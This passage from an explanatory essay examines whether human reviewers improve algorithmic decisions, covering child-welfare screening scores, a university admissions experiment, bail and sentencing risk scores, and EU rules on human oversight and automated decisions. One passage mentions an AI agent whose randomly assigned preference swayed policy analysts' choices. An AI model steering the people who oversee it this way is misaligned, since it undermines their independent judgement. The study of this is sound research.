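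Overriding the score may also have had a downside. The county says that many of the high scores its staff overrode were for older children whose reports did not seem to describe abuse or neglect. Hospital records suggest that these scores reflected a real danger. Among children with a score of 20, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. A child-abuse investigation may be the wrong way to help a suicidal teenager, and the county was considering other services. But a screener who dismissed the score could have missed the danger.

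### Two models that disagreed about the same applicants

The fault in Allegheny was an accident, so researchers could not control which families received wrong scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The experiment relied on the fact that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

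The researchers used the same method to train two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from past data, the first model ranked the admitted applicant higher 86.9% of the time and the second 87.8% of the time. The researchers converted each model's predictions into a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of applicants at each level.

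The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. An applicant could get a 7 or a 5 depending on whether the developers had included an extra year of data. Neither score was known to be worse, so the researchers could randomly choose which one officers saw.

Lee and colleagues call the effect of such differences on decisions algorithmic sensitivity. For each applicant whose scores differed, let *Y*(*H*) be 1 if the university would admit them when officers see the higher score, and 0 if it would not. Let *Y*(*L*) be the same for the lower score. Algorithmic sensitivity is the average difference:

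*AS* = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)]

If the university would admit 40% of applicants with the higher score and 30% of the same applicants with the lower one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The measure doesn't require knowing which applicants the university should have admitted, so it suits decisions without a right answer. Nobody can observe the decision on one applicant under both scores, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average.

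The intervals in the table follow from the standard errors that Lee and colleagues report.

| Applicants whose scores differed | Number | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | +0.29 | −0.65 to 1.23 |
| Two-year model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | +0.56 | −0.34 to 1.46 |
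| All | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | +0.42 | −0.23 to 1.07 |

The researchers could not detect an effect. At Greenfields, by contrast, the AI agent's randomly assigned preference shifted the policy analysts' choices by 72 percentage points. The agent made arguments while the analysts were still working out their approach, whereas the admissions officers saw a single number beside a complete application.

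Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, a difference of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The overall interval does not rule out a higher score having an effect that large. To check that low admission rates were not hiding an effect, Lee and colleagues separately examined applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, whose chances were better. The average difference among them was also only about half a percentage point.

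Lee and colleagues found no consistent sign that the score shown mattered more when the models disagreed more. Showing officers the higher score seemed to help applicants at some sizes of gap and hurt them at others. Their table reverses some of the signs, but the admission rates beside them allow a rough check. Among the roughly 4,000 applicants whose scores differed by three to six points, the university admitted about 3.4% when officers saw the higher score and 2.5% when they saw the lower one. The interval for this difference is about −0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. The difference could be due to chance, especially since this grouping was not planned in advance, but it weakens the case that the scores had no influence when the models strongly disagreed.

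### Protected from the score, or not using it

An officer who never looked at the score would have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero. The model's faults would not affect that officer's decisions, but the officer would also gain nothing from it. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers mostly ignored the score or used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but this would happen even if officers ignored the score, because the models and the officers considered many of the same qualifications.

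The university introduced scores to help officers decide which applications to read first, at a time when it was receiving more applications and fewer test results. The scores could have saved time or brought strong applicants to officers' attention without changing many final decisions, but the experiment did not measure either effect. Because every application had a score, the experiment also can't show whether officers chose better with scores than without them.

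The experiment also tested only differences between the two models. Both learned from the university's past decisions, so if those decisions had undervalued some group of applicants, both models could score that group too low. Officers might repeat this error even if it made little difference to them which score they saw.

The Allegheny evidence is more encouraging about human review, because screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived but still departed from many wrong scores. The admissions experiment better isolates the effect of the displayed score. Neither study clearly shows that reviewers benefited from a model without being misled by its faults.

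### Evidence, training and time

Both groups had plenty of evidence their model did not use. Screeners had the details of the call, and officers had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports. By contrast, the Zurich students, whose adjustments made predicted test scores slightly less accurate, had only the facts the model had used.

Extra evidence alone is probably not enough, since the radiologists in the X-ray experiment misused the AI's predictions even when they had the patient's history. The screeners and officers were trained professionals who could make the decision without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who had never worked without the tool would be as good at overriding it.

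Both groups also had discretion. The university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone, and Allegheny's supervisors could reject even a "mandatory" label. However, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The hint of automation bias in Allegheny appeared in cases labeled "mandatory," where deciding against an investigation required a supervisor's approval.

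Screeners usually had at least half an hour for each report, while the admissions officers were under time pressure from the growing number of applications. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led Allegheny's screeners to sort reports by apparent seriousness before completing the usual review or running the tool. Some reports they had set aside as not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high risk scores. The county found the problem partly by luck, because nobody was monitoring how long reports waited.

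None of these studies varied the evidence, training, discretion or time that reviewers had, so they can't show which mattered most. Even all four together may not be enough for good review. Judges also have case files, experience and broad discretion, yet Lee and colleagues note that judges in Kentucky departed from risk-based recommendations in ways that widened racial gaps.

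## Judges and risk scores in bail and sentencing

Many US judges see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, and they can override it. In one large city, 90% of bail judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, although it was a sum of points that they could have worked out by hand. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges seem to have made fewer mistakes than a similar score would have alone, but seeing the score did not make them more accurate.

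### What the scores predict

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court, require a cash deposit, or keep them in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates what the defendant would do if released. A sentencing score estimates whether a convicted person will offend again.

Dozens of US jurisdictions use a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). As Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it uses the defendant's age and eight details of their criminal history, such as convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, and a flag for the risk of violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rule for turning these into a recommendation.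 The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and anyone can look up how the PSA works.

Some courts use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the method as a trade secret. Judges see three bars, each from 1 to 10, showing the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes COMPAS as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. A judge can check some of the facts that went into the score, but not how much each one affected it.

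### A secret score with written warnings

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided whether judges may use a risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when refusing probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

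Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it worked. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading. It allowed judges to use COMPAS within limits:

- they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be;
- it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community;
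- they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Any report to a judge that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The report must also note that some researchers had questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that the tool was not designed for sentencing.

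These warnings are the same for every defendant, so they give a judge reason to be careful with all COMPAS scores but no way to tell whether Loomis's score was too high. Even the two sides in the case disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it compared men only with other men. The court accepted the use of gender without establishing who was right.

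The court relied on judges to make up for the tool's limits. It cited guidance from the state's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The court expected judges to use similar discretion, but a judge who cannot see how a score was calculated has little basis for deciding when to disagree with it.

The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. If so, the secrecy did not harm Loomis, but the score did not help the judge either. Nobody can test the claim in a single case. A judge could give sound reasons for a sentence that a score had influenced, just as the policy analysts at Greenfields gave sound reasons for choices that a coin flip had largely determined.

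### Withholding the score at random

Researchers can test a score's influence across many cases by withholding it from judges in some of them. In Dane County, court staff calculated the PSA for each case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first year. Judges released defendants without cash bail in 705 of the 943 cases where they did not see the PSA, and in 705 of the 948 where they did.

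The score still had some influence. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often judges required cash bail.

| PSA's recommendation | Cash bail, PSA not shown | Cash bail, PSA shown |
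|---|---|---|
| Release without cash | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) were more lenient when it recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended cash bail. These changes cancelled out, so they did not show up in the overall rate of cash bail.

Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men. Judges released 84% of women without requiring cash bail when they saw the PSA and 79% when they did not. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the PSA widened the gap in how judges treated men and women, even though the score ignores gender.

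### The mistakes nobody sees

To find out whether the judges became more accurate, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done if released. But when a judge jails someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. This is called the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It also gives judges uneven feedback, since they may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but never learn that someone they detained would have been harmless.

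Some defendants who had to post cash would have had no recorded new crime if released without it. Their share of all defendants can't be observed, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate how that share differed with and without the PSA. In the early Dane County data, 52.4% of defendants in the group without the PSA were released without cash and had no recorded new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with the PSA. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same share of each group would have had no recorded new crime if released without cash. The share who would have done so but had to post cash must therefore have been about 0.7 percentage points lower with the PSA.

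A change this small could easily be due to chance. Using the same logic, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change the judges' error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. But it would clearly have required unnecessary cash bail from more people than the judges did. For violent crime, the researchers preferred the judges' decisions to the PSA's as long as an unnecessary cash bail was at least about a third as bad as wrongly releasing someone. Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts. These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

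Most departures from the PSA were harsh in Utah, whereas most in Dane County were lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from a file without a hearing. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release without cash, judges required cash from about 80% when they did not see the PSA and about 72% when they did. Because overrides can be harsh or lenient, their number alone is a poor measure of how human review affects defendants.

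Whether the PSA improved the Utah decisions depends partly on how much weight one gives to avoiding unnecessary cash bail. The more weight one gives it, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. A risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Two defendants may both have a 30% chance of reoffending, but cash bail might prevent one from reoffending and have no effect on the other, or even make reoffending more likely. A judge could therefore be right to treat them differently even though their scores are the same.

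### The 10% of judges who beat the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age and past convictions, with a maximum total of 73 for the risk of missing court and 30 for the risk of new crime. Judges saw the totals converted to a scale from 1 to 6, but they were trained in the points system and had all the facts they needed to recalculate the totals. The simple score predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model, so the city lost little accuracy by using a score that judges could understand.

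A judge may override a score just because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill, the study compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, the study estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70 with the lowest scores.

Some of those 70 would have been people the judge had detained, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. The share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0%, if every detained defendant would have misbehaved, to 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

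They could narrow this range because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, judges who release 70% see misconduct in 10% of those released, judges who release 80% see it in 11%, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending the line suggests that the rate would be about 13% if judges released everyone. Other ways of extending the line gave similar results.

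On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10%, working with the score, did better than the score alone in both accuracy and fairness.

The evidence suggests that the better judges differed from the others in how they used facts the score left out. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. The two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations, though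 far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

Recent events also affected the weaker judges more. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct.

These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the PSA. One reason may be that Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Dane County comparison did not. The PSA there recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%, so some of the PSA's errors came from a strict local rule rather than from poor predictions. A score can rank defendants well by risk and still lead to bad recommendations if officials set the cut-off in the wrong place.

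### Kentucky's lenient default

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require cash bail for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high, and the state did not change the underlying score. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the recommendation stayed the same.

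Decisions not to require cash became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. But the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made leniency 30% to 40% more common in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

The recommendation affected judges' decisions even when it contained no new information. For people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, leniency rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant reoffends. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

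Outside pressure can also make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

The law professor Megan Stevenson, who first studied the policy, found in 2018 that Kentucky's early changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data cover 2011 to 2013, so the effect could have been large at first and faded later.

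The policy also affected Black and white defendants unevenly. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, which found that judges overrode the lenient default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A lenient policy can therefore widen a racial gap even if it helps both groups. Suppose judges had been lenient to 40% of white and 36% of Black moderate-risk defendants, and the policy raised these figures to 60% and 50%. The gap would have grown from 4 percentage points to 10. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, narrowed the racial gap that their tool would have produced.

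### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge who departs from a risk score may be pursuing an aim that the score was never meant to measure. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied the introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. According to Lee and colleagues, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the public safety gains that the designers had expected did not appear.

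Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending tends to rate them as high risk. But a judge may think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, or more likely to reform. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that sentencing also serves to punish, deter and rehabilitate, and that a risk score does not address all of these aims. If Virginia's judges gave up some safety to avoid long sentences for the young, they made a choice about values, and researchers cannot use counts of later crimes to show that it was a mistake.

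The defence that judges override risk scores because they have different aims is weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Judges might still have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but the results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes when each was examined separately. They were also similar across defendants of different races, ages and education levels. Different aims are therefore unlikely to explain most of the harm from overrides.

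The argument also doesn't justify every aim a judge might have. The Kentucky judges who were harsher with Black defendants may have believed they knew something the score missed. A court that accepts "other considerations" as a sufficient reason could not tell this harshness from leniency based on age.

### Overriding a score that anyone can check

Judges have a reasonable excuse for departing from a secret score, since they cannot tell whether it already includes the facts that worry them. A published points table removes that excuse. If a judge can see that the score counted two missed court dates, those dates are no reason to raise the estimate further. But if the defendant was in hospital on both days, the judge knows something that is not included in the score.

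The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could make this distinction, and most of them still did worse than the score. Their main difficulty was judging which extra facts mattered. Even when a score is readable, an override shows only that the judge disagreed with the recommendation. The judge may have had better information, given a fact too much weight, preferred a different balance between safety and liberty, or reacted to a recent case.

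Requiring judges to explain overrides in writing would help distinguish well-founded overrides from mistaken ones. Court staff could confirm a hospital stay, and past cases could show whether an out-of-state address predicts anything. But judges may not know or admit what influenced them, so courts would also need to examine how each judge's overrides turn out. This is feasible for bail where a court assigns cases at random and the law sets one goal. It is much harder for sentencing, where judges may legitimately disagree about the purpose of the sentence.

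A court with such results could train its weaker judges to focus on the facts that the better ones use, or limit the weaker judges' power to override the score. Limiting every judge's overrides would be simpler and, in that city, would probably have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have prevented helpful overrides by the 10% of judges who improved on the score.

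## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for many AI systems. It classes systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk. Developers must document these systems, test their accuracy and manage their risks, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". The law thus relies on people to deal with problems that documentation and testing leave unsolved, which in a complex model include errors that nobody can explain.

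### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment;
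- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a scoring model launched in November 2027 without meeting the new duties. The exemption gives developers a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make a model easier to oversee.

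### What Article 14 asks of a reviewer

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that will use it to carry out, or both. The measures must enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things.

Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions. A provider can describe the limitations it knows about, but a reviewer may miss a new fault, as most physicians in the heart-sound study did.

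Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness offers limited protection, since even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake, overriding a system when it is right, which most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did too often. Training based only on the article's wording could make staff more suspicious without making them more accurate.

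The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. A bank employee can interpret a credit score correctly without being able to judge whether the score is right. Article 14 does not itself require the system to give a reason for each score.

Reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. The policy analysts at Greenfields had this power but seldom used it.

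Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene or stop the system safely, for example with a stop button. This is easy to picture for a machine, but stopping a credit-scoring system would mean assessing applications by hand while someone investigates, which a loan officer can seldom order. Zillow's pricing experts could not stop purchases either.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person rejects 40% of false matches. Together they stop 64% if their mistakes are independent, but only 40% if they miss the same ones because the faces look alike. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have serious consequences.

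### What the organisation using the system must do

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

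Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Before first using AI for credit ratings, organisations must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often assume pointing to an organisation chart is enough. The 2026 amendment also relaxed a general duty to train staff, though reviewers must still be competent. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

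### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

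This wording gives organisations a reason to involve a person, even if that person does very little. If an employee makes the final decision, the organisation can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) warns that the public may then learn very little about how such decisions are made.

The CJEU tested this argument in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how much each counted. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

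The German court hearing the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by Michalsons). This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether national law permitted such scoring.

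The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the score suggests. But it doesn't specify how often a bank must follow the score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases probably does, while one that follows it in 70% is harder to classify. The test also measures how much the bank depends on the score, not whether its staff improve on it. If staff overrode scores at random, the bank would appear less dependent on them, but its decisions would be worse.

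### Explaining a score while protecting trade secrets

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. She could not check whether this information described the calculation behind the refusal.

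An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

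If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors.

The ruling addresses two of the three sources of opacity that Burrell identified. A judge can examine a secret method, and a plain explanation can help someone without technical training. The third source, the complexity of the model, remains. A company may be able to show that a person's score would have been 590 instead of 540 if they had not missed one payment, even if nobody can explain why the model gives that payment so much weight.

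The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people whose cases a human actually decided. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the deployer what role a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

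### Green's case against oversight rules

In a 2022 article, the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can perform that oversight. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he wrote that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

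An oversight rule can make a poor system seem acceptable. Suppose an agency would accept an error rate of 5% but not 10%. It would reject a tool that gets 10% of cases wrong if there were no oversight, but it adopts the tool because it expects reviewers to catch half of the errors. If they catch only a fifth and introduce none of their own, 8% of decisions are wrong.

Green proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after the justification was approved. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible but does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

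The Swedish mammography programme could probably meet Green's standard, because it ran a large randomised trial. The mid-Atlantic city would have struggled to justify letting every bail judge override the score freely. But a small public body may have too few cases to produce convincing evidence, and some decisions have no right answer to test against. The proposal also favours existing practice, because an agency that could not prove that staff would do better with an AI might have to keep relying on unaided staff, whose accuracy nobody has measured.

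### Oversight as a way to contest a decision

One can accept Green's evidence and still want a person involved, because people expect more than accuracy from a decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court said the main purpose of the explanation was to let the woman express her view and contest the decision. She has an interest in having someone listen and respond to her, even if the model is right about most people.

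Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight focuses too much on the professional using the system, and that it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. The argument from dignity is that a human decision-maker can treat that person as someone who is owed reasons. Naming a responsible person also gives the public someone to hold to account, although that person may be blamed for a system they could not control.

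Appeals can also improve accuracy, because applicants have information about themselves that neither the model nor the employee has, such as whether a recorded debt is really theirs. But appeals tend to correct only wrongful refusals, since people who receive a loan they cannot repay usually do not complain about getting it. Appeals also help only applicants who know they can appeal and have the time.

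This defence therefore supports a right to reach someone with the information and authority to change the result, but gives much less support to routine approval by an employee who never hears from the applicant.

### Testing whether oversight works

Regulators could assess compliance using a checklist or a performance test, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of both. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have been told about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. A bank could pass such a checklist even if its staff never contest a score. A performance test would measure whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while working with the system for a set time.

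Performance tests need many cases. Suppose a bank gives its reviewers 500 applications on which the model is right 450 times and wrong 50 times. The reviewers correct 20 of the errors but change 14 right recommendations to wrong ones, a net gain of six correct decisions. The 95% interval for that gain runs from about −4 to 16, so the bank cannot be sure that its reviewers help. With 2,000 applications and the same rates, the net gain would be 24, with an interval from about 4 to 44. Those reviews would take more than 330 hours at ten minutes each. A large bank could spare the staff time, but a small lender might not be able to.

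Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a performance test if the results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear pass that is misleading, and no test would follow. They also point out that some duties lack a clear right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The European Commission reported that CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standards, had missed their August 2025 deadline.

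In the review for the French data-protection authority, Barot favours two arrangements that let the person form an independent view. In the first, the AI offers an alternative after the person has considered the case. In the second, the person and the AI judge separately and a third party settles disagreements. The results from Berger and colleagues support the second. The evidence for the first is weaker, since physicians in the heart-sound study did no better when they judged before seeing the AI's answer.

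Barot also concludes that letting an algorithm choose which cases go to a person meets the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act only if people are involved at several levels. This could rule out useful arrangements, such as Agarwal and colleagues' division of X-rays between the AI and radiologists. The Swedish programme avoids this problem because at least one radiologist reads every scan.

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop." It suits a remotely controlled robot, which sends information to an operator and receives instructions back. In a loan decision, the person usually sends no instructions back to the system, and the phrase does not specify what the person sees or can change. Wilson and colleagues compare its use in marketing to greenwashing, and suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. These two questions would improve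 a compliance checklist, although the paper does not measure how often the phrase misleads people.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the reviewer's skill. Reviewers need to discuss difficult cases with colleagues, report problems to developers and hear from the people affected. Allegheny County shows why this might matter, since screeners there noticed scores that seemed inaccurate months before the tool stopped producing wrong ones. Banks's argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it. Discussion could make reviewers' mistakes more alike, so an organisation might want them to record their own judgements before discussing a case.

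### One credit score under both laws

Suppose a bank introduces a new scoring system in 2028 and normally refuses applicants who score below 580. An applicant who scores 540 started a better-paid job last month, and her credit file wrongly includes a default by someone with the same name. According to National Law Review, credit assessment is among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the oversight duties apply. The two-person rule does not apply because the system does not identify people biometrically.

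| What the reviewer must be able to do | What the companies could provide | What this means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A notice that income data may be three months old | The employee knows that the score probably leaves out her new job |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and tests with planted errors | The employee may still accept the score on a busy day |
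| Interpret the score | The scale, the cut-off and the main factors | The default looks like a good reason for the low score |
| Override it | Authority to approve the loan | The employee can help her only after finding a reason to |
| Stop the system | A way to alert a manager who can suspend it | One wrong default does not reveal whether other files are mixed up |

The notice about income data lets the employee take the new job into account with little risk of counting it twice, which is usually a problem with opaque scores. The false default is harder to catch because it is wrong in both the records and the score.

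Her right to an explanation depends on how the bank uses the score. If staff refuse almost everyone below 580, the score itself probably counts as an automated decision. The scoring company then needs a legal basis for the score and has to explain it. The company might tell her that she would have scored 610 without the default, and she would recognise the mistake at once.

If the bank's staff genuinely weigh each application, the applicant can ask the bank for an explanation under Article 86. The bank can tell her about the default if it sees the main factors behind her score. If it receives only the score, it can tell her little more than that it was too low, and she would have to request her data from the scoring company to find the error.

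Once she finds the mistake, she can have the record corrected and ask the bank to reconsider. But the person who really defaulted may have a score that is too high, and since that person has no reason to complain, the bank would have to find that error itself.

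## Who is blamed when a reviewed recommendation is wrong

A person who reviews an AI's recommendations for an organisation has the job of finding errors. If an error gets through, people may blame the reviewer, and a court may hold the reviewer legally liable. The job, the blame and the liability can fall on different people. For example, a rejected applicant might blame the bank employee who approved a wrong credit score, while the bank pays compensation and the company that built the model pays nothing.

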